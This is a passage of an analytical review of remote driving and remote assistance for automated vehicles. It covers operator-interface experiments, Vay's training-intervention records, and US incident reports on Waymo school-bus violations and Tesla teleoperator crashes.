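Wolf and Diermeyer asked their nine specialists which information an operator needs at each stage of a handover. Five considered remote driving and four considered remote assistance. They rated 57 items, from camera video to oil temperature, as irrelevant (0), nice to have (1) or necessary (2). All nine rated the camera feed and the vehicle's speed as necessary while the operator is guiding or driving the vehicle.

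Their answers differed more for the moment of handover. Highlighting of other road users scored 1.4 for remote driving but only 0.25 for remote assistance, and highlighting of obstacles scored 1.8 and 0.75. The specialists may have assumed that an assistant can rely on the vehicle to avoid collisions. If so, they gave little weight to cases where the vehicle has failed to interpret what is in front of it. With four or five people in each group, one person's opinion can also change these averages considerably.

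In *Far Out*, a doctoral thesis from Munich, Graf (2024) asked ten people in the car industry to choose from a list of 80 kinds of information. All ten wanted the main display to show obstacles, and nine wanted it to show a view all around the vehicle. None had relevant experience of controlling an automated vehicle remotely. Such studies are useful for deciding what to test, but people can want information that does not help them or fail to ask for information that would.

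Wolf and Diermeyer tested two versions of a display online with 36 people, who clicked through photographs of an American neighbourhood. One version always showed everything, while the other showed fewer items when the car was driving itself. Participants completed the task in a median of 41 seconds with the reduced version and 62 seconds with the full one. They found the reduced version easier to use, but clicked in the wrong place 14 times with it, compared with 10 times with the full version.

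All participants used the full display first and then repeated the same scene with the reduced one. Practice could therefore explain the faster times. The scene had no moving road users, so the test did not measure whether less clutter helps an operator notice a pedestrian.

### Aids for noticing hazards

An aid can make people feel better informed without helping them find more hazards. Wang and colleagues tested a vibrating vest with eighteen students and researchers at Cranfield University, who monitored a simulated car and a drone. In the car scenario, up to three vehicles converged on the car being monitored, and vibrations on the participant's back indicated the direction of each one. Participants used four camera feeds, the vest with the screens off, or both.

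In the car scenario, average self-rated awareness was 21.3 with the cameras alone, 23.7 with the vest alone and 25.5 with both. Across the car and drone scenarios, ratings were significantly higher in both vest conditions than with the cameras alone, and workload did not change significantly. Participants also had to report how many vehicles were approaching, from where and in what order, but the researchers did not analyse the accuracy of those reports.

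Awareness ratings are not enough on their own, because people who had only the vest and could not see the road rated their awareness higher than people who could see it. They may well have known more about the approaching cars, since the simulator controlled those cars and could always give the right cue. But the vest could not have alerted them to a child at the kerb. An alarm also marked the start of each hazard, so the experiment did not test whether people would have noticed it unprompted.

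Highlighting hazards in the video is a more common idea. For *Evaluation of different HMIs to improve operator hazard perception and user experience*, a study of remote operation for automated shuttles, Srinivasan, Tribulowski and Lindner showed 37 people 15 short videos of real scenes. The hazards had no highlighting, a box around them, or a box and a warning sign. Participants found the task easier with highlighting but did not rate the hazards as significantly more or less critical.

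Despite the title, the researchers measured how difficult and how critical the scenes seemed, not whether people spotted hazards sooner or more often. They report that scenes seemed less difficult when the hazard appeared suddenly or could be predicted from somebody's behaviour. They do not list a reduction for hazards signalled by the surroundings, such as a parked van that could hide a child.

Graf also tested what people knew about the scene. Eighteen participants looked at recordings from a real automated car that had met either an obstacle or a closed road. They pressed a button when they felt they understood the situation well enough to take over, and then answered questions about it. In half of the scenes they had only a basic view, and in the rest they also had an interface that highlighted obstacles, predicted other road users' paths and added a second screen with a map and laser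 measurements.

Participants answered 51 per cent of the questions correctly with the interface, compared with 31 per cent without it, but they took 35 seconds to press the button instead of 17. Perceived workload did not change significantly. The gain in accuracy could outweigh the delay when the car is stopped, but a car moving at 50 km/h would travel an extra 250 metres in those 18 seconds.

The extra time may explain part of the improvement. Graf found that participants tended to score about half a percentage point higher for each additional second they took, so the extra 18 seconds would account for about 9 of the 20 points gained. This estimate is rough because a correlation does not show that looking longer caused people to know more. A fairer test would have given both groups the same viewing time. Even with the interface, participants felt ready when they could answer only about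 half of the questions.

Graf's next experiment limited the viewing time. This time, the display marked places where the vehicle's software might be wrong. The software labels each part of the camera picture, such as road, sky or vehicle. A second program generates a new picture from those labels and compares it with the original. If the software has labelled a traffic cone as road, the new picture has no cone, and the display puts a warning sign where the two pictures differ.

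This approach addresses a weakness of ordinary highlighting, which can mark only what the software has recognised. Fifteen people watched a simulated junction where road works blocked the car's path. After seven seconds, the group with warning signs answered 40 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 10 per cent for the group without them. After ten seconds, the group with the signs scored 80 per cent. The thesis gives two different scores for the other group, 50 and 37.5 per cent.

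The improvement was statistically significant, but each average came from only four or five people looking at a single scene. Graf concludes that the signs reduce takeover time, although the experiment fixed the viewing time and did not measure how long people needed. The result is promising evidence that a marker can help people find the reason for a request, but it provides little evidence about how well they would notice anything else.

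None of these experiments reports how often people missed an unmarked hazard next to a marked one. Marking one hazard may make people more likely to miss others. In the second Delft experiment, people who saw a stationary car ahead were much less likely to be looking at the mirror a second later, and a bright box around a hazard might hold attention in the same way. The box might equally save the operator time to search the rest of the scene. Researchers could test this by leaving one hazard unmarked in some of the videos.

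### Participants and staged events

Most of these experiments had between 15 and 37 participants, which is enough to detect large average differences but not rare mistakes. If one approval in 200 were dangerous, a study with 100 approvals would have about a 60 per cent chance of including none.

The participants also differed from working operators. Scania's staff knew a lot about automated vehicles and may have judged a system built for their employer more favorably than outsiders would. Many of the others were students or young engineers. They might react faster than older operators and be more comfortable with screens, but they had not learned from months of handling requests what a dangerous scene looks like. Training could correct some of their mistakes. For example, one participant in the Colley experiment asked for a way to reverse the car, although the interface already had one.

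Frequent staged events probably made participants more alert than they would be on a quiet shift, and left them little time to become complacent. An operator who has approved hundreds of good paths may stop checking them, much as the driver in the Florida crash seems to have come to trust Autopilot over months of use, but participants in these studies each handled at most a few dozen requests.

No real vehicle could crash, either. Schrank and colleagues reminded participants that they were responsible for their passengers' safety, but also asked them to make the journey quick and smooth. Real operators face the same conflict between safety and speed with more at stake, and a queue of waiting vehicles might make them hurry. In a better test, participants would work a whole shift in which nearly every proposed path was safe, but one led the car towards a person its software had missed.

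## Field records of trained remote drivers

Vay, a company with operations in Berlin and Las Vegas, has records of trained staff driving real cars through city traffic from an office. Popular Science's *What is teledriving?* describes its Las Vegas service, in which a remote driver brings an empty car to a customer, the customer drives it, and a remote driver takes over again when the trip ends. No automated system shares the driving, so the remote driver has watched the street since setting off, and errors on the way do not come from taking over partway through a drive.

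*Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) analysed 183 occasions between August 2023 and December 2024 when a safety driver in the car overrode a remote driver's error. Hans and Adamy's longer paper, *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, covers the same cases. The 25 remote drivers, all in training, drove a total of 14,292 km. Safety drivers intervened about 1.3 times per 100 km, or once every three and a half hours of driving.

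### The workstation, the streets and the training

Vay's remote drivers sit in front of three screens and use a car's steering wheel and pedals. The wheel pushes back against their hands, and headphones play street sounds from microphones on the outside of the car. Blue lines over the video mark the car's path, with an extra metre on each side to help drivers keep clear of opening doors. The screens also show the current latency, and a gauge displays the braking and acceleration forces that a person in the car would feel.

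Vay limited the drives to streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less, in daylight, without rain, snow or ice, and with reliable mobile coverage. The record therefore does not include rainy nights, for which viewers in Neumeier's survey found no picture good enough.

*Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) describes the training of remote drivers who had all held a licence for at least two years. The training begins with theory and practice on private ground, where trainees get used to latency and to the manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe stop if something fails. They then drive on public roads with a safety driver and learn the local streets, including junctions that are hard to read and places with a weak signal. According to Vay's *How we train our Remote Drivers for safety*, the safety driver coaches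 them throughout the drive.

Trainees say aloud what they intend to do and what they see changing around the car. If a trainee departs from the announced plan, breaks a traffic rule or creates a potentially unsafe situation, the safety driver takes over by pressing a pedal or turning the wheel.

### What the remote drivers got wrong

Hans and Adamy sorted the interventions afterwards from video. The counts below follow from the percentages they give.

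| Error | Cases | Where it tended to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting late to other road users or obstacles | 69 | Two-thirds at junctions, most below 6 mph |
| Leaving the lane | 41 | Often in slow turns, and to the left in 32 cases |
| Braking late for a stop sign or traffic light | 35 | Nearly all above 6 mph |
| Misjudging a light that was turning red | 14 | Nine cases above 19 mph |
| Other | 24 | Various |

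The trainees' spoken commentary helps to distinguish failures to notice from failures to act, which the delay experiments could not do. Drivers with less than 200 km of remote experience braked late for a sign or light 27 times. In 25 of those cases, they had recognised it and called it out but did not brake well enough. In the other two, they did not react because they were concentrating on other road users. However, a driver who calls out a sign may still have seen it later than a person in the car would.

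The 14 cases involving lights turning red had more to do with judgement than eyesight. In ten of them, the safety driver thought the remote driver had made the wrong decision, either trying to get through or braking too hard. In the other four, the remote driver reacted too late, too slowly or not at all.

The largest category is harder to explain. The researchers call it being "impatient", but define it as failing to react in time to other road users or objects. A driver who pulls out in front of an approaching car may not have seen it, may have misjudged its speed, or may have decided to go anyway. Only the first is a failure to notice a hazard, and the published counts do not distinguish between the three.

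Low speeds may be prominent in the table because cars spend a lot of time moving slowly near junctions, where more can also go wrong. Finding out whether slow driving is the most dangerous part of the job would require the number of errors per junction crossed or per minute at each speed.

### How serious the errors were

The longer paper grades each intervention by what the error caused or could have caused. Its scale is based partly on an international vehicle safety standard and German traffic law.

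| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S3 and S2 | A significant chance of an accident with life-threatening or fatal injuries (S3) or serious ones (S2) |
| S1 | A significant chance of major damage to the car, with injuries unlikely or at most moderate |
| S0 | A significant chance of minor damage, such as a scratch |
| M2 | Others forced into an emergency manoeuvre, or a severe violation such as running a red light |
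| M1 | Others forced to react, but not in an emergency, or a lesser violation such as missing a stop sign |
| M0 | A problem for the remote driver that nobody outside the car would notice |
| U3 to U1 | An uncomfortable moment for a passenger (U3), or an unusual situation that the driver handled well (U2 and U1) |

The researchers report 104 cases at M1 and 22 at M2, but only one at S0 and one at S1. Two of the 183 errors therefore carried a significant chance of damaging the car, and neither was likely to cause serious injury. Two cases in 14,292 km of driving are too few to establish a rate, and the true figure could be anywhere from about one in 2,000 km to one in 59,000 km.

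The grades also depend on who was nearby. Missing a stop sign at an empty junction is an M1 error, but the same mistake could kill a crossing cyclist. When the safety driver acts early, nobody knows how the situation would have ended. Hans and Adamy acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the errors would have led to real danger.

### The learning curve

Interventions fell steeply over the first 400 km of remote driving, roughly 20 hours at the trainees' average speeds, and changed little after 400 to 500 km. For the three categories that Hans and Adamy break down by experience, the rates per 1,000 km work out as follows.

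| Error | First 200 km | From 200 to 800 km |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting late to other road users or obstacles | 11.9 | 2.0 |
| Leaving the lane | 8.2 | 0.7 |
| Braking late for a sign or light | 6.5 | 0.8 |

Lane-keeping improved twelvefold, while late reactions to other people and obstacles fell sixfold. After the first 200 km, those late reactions made up 20 of the 35 remaining errors in these categories. With practice, drivers may therefore learn to control the car sooner than they learn to deal with traffic, although the later error counts are small.

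The drivers' average speed per session rose from about 11 mph in the first 200 km to 14 mph later, so slowing down does not explain their improvement. But part of the improvement may not be learning. All 25 drivers contributed to the first 200 km, but only 16 contributed to the stretch from 500 to 800 km. If weaker drivers left the programme, average performance would have improved even if nobody got better. Safety drivers may also have waited longer before stepping in once they trusted a trainee.

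Vehicle sensor data suggest that remote drivers improve with experience. Hans and colleagues followed 14 remote drivers over 24,221 km, including drives with nobody in the car. Harsh braking, steering and acceleration became less common up to about 600 km, while average speed levelled off from about 400 km. The researchers caution that the small group makes the margins of error wide. Smoother driving also does not necessarily mean that drivers notice hazards better, because a driver who fails to see a pedestrian may not brake at all.

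Drivers' own estimates of how long they took to adapt vary much more. For *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation*, Hardin, Salvini and colleagues surveyed 16 working remote drivers from five companies and interviewed four. Some felt they had adapted to latency after one or two drives, while others needed a couple of months. One estimated about 500 km, which is close to where Vay's curve flattens. The companies are anonymous, so some of these drivers may also appear in Vay's records.

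### Stopping a car without feeling it slow down

Interventions are rare, so the longer paper also examines harsh braking as a possible early sign of trouble. Over 2,644 km, 20 remote drivers braked harder than 2.5 m/s² a total of 558 times, or about once every 4.7 km. Some of these drives had a safety driver in the car and others had nobody. In 89 per cent of the cases where drivers braked late for a stop sign or red light, they had been travelling faster than 12 mph. In a separate group of stops, they braked harder than the situation required, usually before a junction.

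Small misjudgements can cause such stops. A car at 19 mph needs about 18 metres to stop if it brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared, and about 14 metres at 2.5. A driver who starts braking 4 metres too late, a delay of less than half a second at that speed, has to brake harshly. Latency like that measured on other remotely driven cars could cause a delay that long, though drivers can learn to allow for latency that stays constant.

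In a questionnaire, 11 of 19 Vay drivers described braking as a challenge, mentioning the lack of physical feedback and the difficulty of judging speed and distance. Most had already driven more than 1,000 km remotely, so braking seems to stay difficult after the number of interventions has levelled off, although they may have been remembering their first weeks. Other working drivers told Hardin and colleagues that speed was hard to estimate because they felt no forces and the cameras altered their field of view.

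Experienced drivers used rules and visual cues to make up for a missing sensation, which may be why their habits take time to learn. One lined up a marker on the screen with the stop line. Another released the accelerator "a few meters before I think I even have to brake". One driver reported looking 15 seconds ahead for pedestrians and cyclists.

Harsh acceleration was even more common, with 979 events, but it is a poor measure of danger. Experienced drivers pulled away hard more often than novices, and one driver said it is easy to forget how quickly electric cars accelerate. A harsh event does not necessarily begin with a perceptual mistake.

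### The same people inside and outside the car

People driving from inside a car also brake harshly and miss stop signs, and Vay's papers include no estimate of how often these drivers would have done so from the driver's seat. Schippers, Schrank and colleagues (2025) made the direct comparison missing from the Las Vegas records, though on a small scale, in *A Motion for No Motion*. Twenty people each drove a Toyota Prius round a test track in Delft from the driver's seat, remotely from a fixed seat, and remotely from a platform that reproduced the car's movements. The order varied, so practice should not explain the differences between conditions.

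Remote drivers stopped further from the line and left a wider gap when passing an obstacle than they did when driving from inside the car, but they followed the lane about as accurately. They rated their workload at least 70 per cent higher and their situation awareness lower. The lower awareness ratings may reflect reduced confidence as much as poorer knowledge of the situation.

The moving platform let participants feel the road surface better, but it made no significant difference to any measure of driving, including how accurately they stopped. The researchers suspect that the camera's position and perspective affected stopping accuracy. The result weakens the idea that missing motion alone explains the trouble with braking in Las Vegas. It does not rule the idea out, because remote drivers in Delft never exceeded 11 km/h, a speed at which the forces are slight, whereas most late stops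 in Las Vegas began above 19 km/h.

Vay's trainees stopped too late and the Delft participants too early. Poor judgement of distance could explain both errors, but the Delft drivers were also free to be cautious because they were on a closed track with no traffic behind them.

Working remote drivers also report that the job takes more effort. In the survey by Hardin and colleagues, 69 per cent found it more stressful than being a safety driver in the car, and nobody found it less stressful. When the researchers asked about feeling disengaged, one driver answered, "We don't have that sensation. Ever", and others agreed. This counts against the worry that remote work feels like a game, at least for people who steer all the time. Assistants who only answer occasional requests might feel differently.

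### From continuous driving to handover

Vay's drivers had followed the street from the start, so their record doesn't show the delays and errors that occur when a driver has to work out an unfamiliar scene after a request. It does reflect how latency, cameras and missing sensations impair remote driving, but it mixes these effects with those of inexperience and with the errors that any driver makes. Vay could separate them by having the same people drive the same routes from inside the car.

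The selection of cases also omits some of the disadvantages of remoteness. Hans and Adamy excluded interventions caused by technical failures, although frozen pictures and lost connections are dangers peculiar to remote driving. They also excluded interventions they attributed to other people's mistakes, but an alert driver may foresee some of these, such as a car pulling out of a side street without warning. The record therefore contains the least evidence on the sudden hazards that test perception most.

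The error rate in the training drives may also be too low because trainees spoke their observations aloud, which could have made them search the street more carefully than they would alone, or too high because having a safety driver with a brake pedal could have made them bolder. Hans works in Vay's operational safety department, which supported the research, so the company had an interest in the results. Vay allowed errors that reflect badly on it to be published, but outsiders cannot check which interventions the researchers excluded.

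Given those limits, the record suggests that trained people can drive remotely in easy conditions with few serious errors once they have had some practice. It does not show whether an operator could do as well after a handover, because Vay's data cover only drivers who already know the scene. In the timing model, understanding an unfamiliar scene added far more to the stopping distance than latency did.

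An operator who drives only when an automated vehicle is stuck also gets less practice. If each request involved 200 metres of remote driving, the operator would need 2,000 requests to reach 400 km. Unless the company provided separate practice, the operator might spend months in the early stage of learning, when skill improves fastest. The drivers interviewed by Hardin and colleagues thought that even experts must drive daily to keep their skills.

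Knowing the street may also matter. Hans and colleagues compared drivers trained for a particular area with drivers who had only general training. Those with area training averaged 110 km between harsh left turns, compared with 19 km for the others, and braked harshly less often. But they also drove 1,833 km on just 9 km of streets, passing each stretch about 200 times on average, while the others drove about 1,670 km across a network of 1,767 km. The difference could therefore reflect familiarity with the streets, or the streets themselves, as much as training. An operator who receives requests from all over a city is more like the drivers with only general training.

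Working remote drivers surveyed by Hardin and colleagues said it took them from a few minutes to an hour to feel immersed in a drive. One could not imagine wanting to change drivers "on the fly", because it takes time to get one's bearings. These drivers already knew the equipment, so practice does not seem to remove the difficulty of taking over suddenly, although feeling immersed is not the same as knowing where a cyclist is.

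Much of the record does not apply to remote assistance, because an assistant who chooses a path does not keep the car in its lane or judge how hard to brake. The drivers' late reactions to other road users are more relevant, since an assistant can also overlook a pedestrian or misjudge a gap.

### Records since the training drives

Vay has since operated for long periods with no one in the car. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025* (2025), a preview of a conference talk on the company's work, presents more than two years of such driving as confirmation that the system is safe. However, it doesn't give the number of crashes or errors, or the distance driven, which would be needed to calculate a rate. Vay's *In this edition* (2026) reports more than 50,000 customer trips in Las Vegas, also without safety figures.

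Those trips could provide some of the missing evidence on handover. Each time a customer finishes with a car, a remote driver has to connect to it, presumably while it is parked, and drive it away through a scene they have not been watching. Researchers could directly estimate the effect of this sudden entry by comparing errors in the first minute after connecting with errors later in the same drive. The driver and equipment would be the same in both periods, although pulling out of a parking space is a different task from driving down a street.

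Evidence from other operators is mostly reports of individual crashes. ArenaEV's *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed by latest NHTSA report* describes three collisions involving Teslas under remote control, at least two of them after a request for help.

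## Crash and incident reports from robotaxi services

Vay's remote drivers usually stay with a car from the start of a drive, while remote operators of robotaxis more often join partway. US federal records describe several occasions when this went wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes non-binding recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety, collects crash reports from companies that run automated vehicles, and can press for recalls.

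### A school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, drove past a school bus that was picking up children. The car hit nobody. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives the sequence of events, based partly on video.

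The westbound bus had stopped in the right-hand lane of a road with two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The Waymo, traveling east in the left-hand through-lane, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.

The stopped Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, this time in the lane to the Waymo's right. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

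The agent gave a wrong answer, and the car moved after receiving it. The NTSB has not determined why the agent was wrong. The cause could be the picture, the wording of the question, or the agent's workload or judgement, and each would need a different remedy. A headline in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), went further than the board.

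The most important missing information is what the agent saw. The NTSB has not reported whether the agent used the live cameras, the car's graphic or the rewind function, whether the stop arms were visible on the screen, or how clear the picture was. The day was clear and dry, so weather is unlikely to have obscured the agent's view.

The board has also not published how long the agent looked, but it was probably not very long, because every step took place during a single stop to load children. The latency is not known either, but an ordinary delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter, because the signals were active the whole time. A frozen picture, or a replay from before the bus extended its arms, could have misled the agent much more.

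The question itself may have caused confusion because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and "No" could answer either part. An agent who recognised the bus may have misread its strobing lights, since a quick look at a poor picture might catch them while they were dark, although that would not explain missing the stop arms. School Bus Fleet reports that Waymo later worked with the school district on tests to better understand the lighting patterns of stop arms, which suggests that the signals were hard to interpret, at least for the software.

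The other cars might have misled the agent too. Reuters reported in The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to send its question. The NTSB lists the events but does not say that the cars prompted the question. It does report that one car passed the bus between the question and the answer. That car was travelling in the same direction as the Waymo, so it may well have appeared in the front camera view. An agent who had just connected and saw it pass might have taken this as a sign that the bus was not loading. On Neisser's account, that expectation would have made the agent less likely to search for the stop arms.

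The three earlier cars drove between the Waymo and the bus. If the remote agent was already connected, the cars may have briefly blocked the agent's view of the stop arms. This is a guess, because nobody has published what was on the agent's screen.

The case does not establish that distance caused the mistake. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus during that stop were ordinary passenger vehicles whose drivers were presumably looking straight at it, though some of them may have ignored the signals rather than misread them. An active driver would still have had some advantages, and might have seen the bus slow down, the arms swing out and the children waiting.

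The incident exposes a weakness in relying on a person when the software is uncertain. The car had already stopped, as the law required, and would have done nothing wrong by waiting. A Waymo can reject a remote assistant's advice, but that protection is probably weakest when the advice concerns something the software could not determine itself.

### Other school-bus violations

Waymo had recalled its software a month earlier because its cars were passing school buses, though the cause was different. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its software is designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. After an update in August 2025, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault and finished installing a correction on 17 November.

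The correction made the software prioritize staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. If an agent answers that there is no such bus, that priority no longer applies. Waymo could therefore have fully corrected the original fault and still had the January incident.

Other violations followed the correction. The NTSB added an incident on 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents it had identified took place after the correction, and it is now looking for their causes.

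Nobody outside the investigation can tell how many of those incidents involved a remote agent. NHTSA marked its totals as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). A Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), gives partial figures of 19 violations documented by the Austin school district and six by schools in Atlanta. The January case shows one way a violation can happen, but the others may not have happened the same way.

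Koopman criticizes Waymo's response in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He notes that the Austin school district asked the company to stop driving while school buses were running, and that Waymo refused. Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. He roughly estimates that Waymo's record on school-bus violations may be ten times worse than that of human drivers. He also warns against guessing at the root cause before the NTSB finishes its investigation, which began in January 2026 and which he expects to take 12 to 24 months.

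Waymo disagrees about how its cars compare with human drivers. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, and none of the incidents had involved a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). He also said that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, Education Week (2026) reports. In November, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

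Koopman counts violations while Waymo points to the absence of collisions, so they are partly measuring different things. By March 2026, Austin's schools had recorded thousands of violations in the 2025–26 school year, mostly by human drivers, but people also drive past far more buses than Waymo's cars do. A fair comparison would need violation rates per encounter with a bus for both human drivers and Waymo's cars on the same streets.

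### Tesla crashes under remote control

A remote operator at Tesla can take over the driving. This leads to a different kind of error, because the operator has to steer past obstacles as well as recognise them.

Three crashes are known in some detail. Details of the first two became public only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting the crash descriptions in its reports to NHTSA. Tesla had argued that publishing them would cause it financial harm, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows*.

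| Date and place | Why the operator took over | What the car hit | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car had stopped in a street and would not go forward | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor asked for help with navigation | A temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end road | A tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

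In both Austin crashes, the safety monitor, a Tesla employee riding in the car, had requested the help. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that there were no passengers. The monitor in the July crash had minor injuries but did not go to hospital, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved*. The monitors' presence did not prevent either crash, although the descriptions do not mention whether they tried to intervene.

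All three cars were stopped when the operator took control, and all three hit something stationary. These crashes therefore don't fit the main danger in the timing model, which is that a car travels far while the operator works out the scene. The operators could have studied the scene before setting off, unless something was hurrying them.

Latency probably accounts for only a small part of the stopping distance. Like the timing model, the next table assumes 0.3 seconds of latency, 1.5 seconds to react and braking at 5 metres per second squared. These values are not measurements of Tesla's system.

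| Speed | Distance travelled during latency | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 m | 1.7 m |
| 8 mph | 1.1 m | 7.7 m |
| 9 mph | 1.2 m | 8.9 m |

An operator who recognised the barricade from 10 metres away could have stopped in time despite the latency. At 2 mph, latency matters only if the vehicle comes within centimetres of the stump. The speeds were low partly because Tesla limits how fast its staff may drive remotely.

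Steering delay could matter more. The steering on the Kia that Testouri and colleagues tested in Luxembourg took up to 0.75 seconds to follow the operator's wheel. A car at 8 mph travels 2.7 metres in that time. In the July crash, the operator "gradually increased vehicle speed" and turned towards the left side of the street, according to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026). If the car straightened up late, it could have gone further left than the operator intended. But a driver with a clear view of the kerb would normally leave more room than that extra distance.

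Low objects can drop out of a forward camera's view as the car approaches them, and the operator then has to remember where they are. The damage in the January crash is consistent with this. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), a copy of Tesla's filing, records scrapes on the front-left wing and tyre. The car had nearly cleared the barricade, so the operator may have lost sight of it near that corner.

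Darkness may have made this harder. The filing lists the time as 03:44 without a time zone. In January, it would have been dark in Austin whether the local time was 3:44 a.m. or, if the filing used Universal Time, 9:44 p.m.

The scrapes could also have happened if the operator saw the barricade throughout but misjudged the gap on a flat screen. However, remote drivers do not always leave too little room. In a study by Schippers and colleagues in Delft, remote drivers left a wider gap beside an obstacle than they did when driving from inside the car. They were on a test track and knew what the obstacle was, whereas Tesla's operator had taken over at a construction site that may have been unfamiliar.

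The descriptions contain no direct evidence of haste. They do not include how long the operators looked at the scene before driving or whether other cars were waiting for help. In the July crash, the speed increased gradually, which is slight evidence against a sudden press on the accelerator, but an operator can accelerate gently and still set off too soon.

The Houston crash may have the simplest explanation. Tesla called the stump "hidden", and if grass covered it, a driver in the car might have hit it too. But that driver would have felt the car tilt as it left the road and could have got out to look. A remote operator would need equipment or somebody at the scene to detect the tilt or check the ground. Hitting the stump may also have been the second mistake, since the car had already left the road for the slope. It is unclear from Tesla's description whether the operator meant to use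 the grass to turn round.

These three cases fit the pattern Electrek describes, in which the automated system gets stuck, a person takes over and the person crashes the car. But crash reports cannot show how badly such takeovers usually go, because they omit those in which the operator frees the car without hitting anything. They therefore do not support Electrek's use of the three cases as evidence of "how badly that goes when it happens". Tesla has no public relations team, and its descriptions in the filings are its main account of what happened.

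Electrek contrasts Tesla with Waymo, which told Senator Markey that it has not used remote driving. Specially trained Waymo staff can prompt a stuck car to move at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles, but the company says they have never done so outside training. Moving so slowly reduces the damage from a mistake, but it would not necessarily have prevented the contact in Houston, where the car was moving at 2 mph.

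### Five crashes or three

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, newsletter, 24 November 2026) includes a count of five Tesla crashes with a remote driver in control. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the remote driver took over. The report on the fifth crash gives no reason for the takeover.

The newsletter gives no dates, places or descriptions for the two additional crashes. They are probably recent, because Electrek counted only three in reports up to mid-June, while Motorhead's figures run to September. Since the three known crashes all began with a stationary car, the report with no stated reason must be one of the newer two. Until both crashes are fully described, the count of five depends on Motorhead's reading of the federal data.

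Searching only the report field for the type of driver or operator would miss some of these crashes. The Houston report was the first in which Tesla listed the driver as remote. In the January report, that field contains "None" and the automated system is listed as "verified engaged", although the description makes clear that a person had taken control. Motorhead found no remote operator marked in two of the five reports.

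The wording makes it harder to tell what the remote operator did. Tesla's Houston description refers to a "remote assistance operator" and to the automated system "being supported remotely", which suggests advice, but the driver field indicates remote driving. SAE International defines these as different activities, and the difference determines whether the likely error is a bad answer or bad steering.

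### After a collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five cars were waiting in line at a junction. The girl got out of the last car and ran into the road between it and the car in front. The Waymo, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front-right corner.

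The NTSB's account does not include a remote agent before the impact. A person watching remotely would have had little chance to help by reacting to the child, because under the same assumptions as in the Tesla calculation, the car would have travelled almost 14 metres before a remote braking command took effect. The person could have helped only by treating the line of cars outside a school as a latent hazard and slowing the Waymo before anybody appeared.

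As part of its investigation, NHTSA asks in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) whether the car was cautious enough, given that it was near a school during drop-off hours and young pedestrians were present. In a reply quoted by Education Week, Waymo says the reduction in impact speed demonstrates the safety benefit of its system.

After the collision, a remote agent, also in Novi, called the emergency number and later directed the car to move to the kerb. Before moving a car in that situation, an agent needs to know where the injured person is and whether anyone helping is near the wheels. The girl had walked to the eastern kerb, where a northbound car would normally pull over. The car moved to the kerb north of the crash site and stayed there until police arrived. The NTSB reports no further harm.

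The board has not published how quickly the agent called, what the agent could see or hear, or how the agent checked that the way was clear. NHTSA has said it will also examine Waymo's response after the impact. For now, remote assistance apparently worked in this case, which is public only because the car had hit someone.

### What incident reports can measure

Crashes per takeover would be the most useful measure of Tesla's remote driving, but Tesla does not disclose how often its operators intervene. Five crashes in 1,000 takeovers would be a rate of one in 200, which would be alarming for such a simple manoeuvre, while five in 100,000 would be one in 20,000.

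Motorhead counts 43 crashes involving Tesla's robotaxis since July 2025, so remote drivers were in control in about 12 per cent of them. Remote driving probably makes up much less than 12 per cent of the distance, since operators step in mainly to free stuck cars. If so, the crash rate per mile is higher under remote control than under the automated system. A higher rate would not show that the operators are worse drivers, because they take over at dead ends and construction sites that the automated system could not manage. A better comparison would be with people who get into a parked car at the same spot and drive it away.

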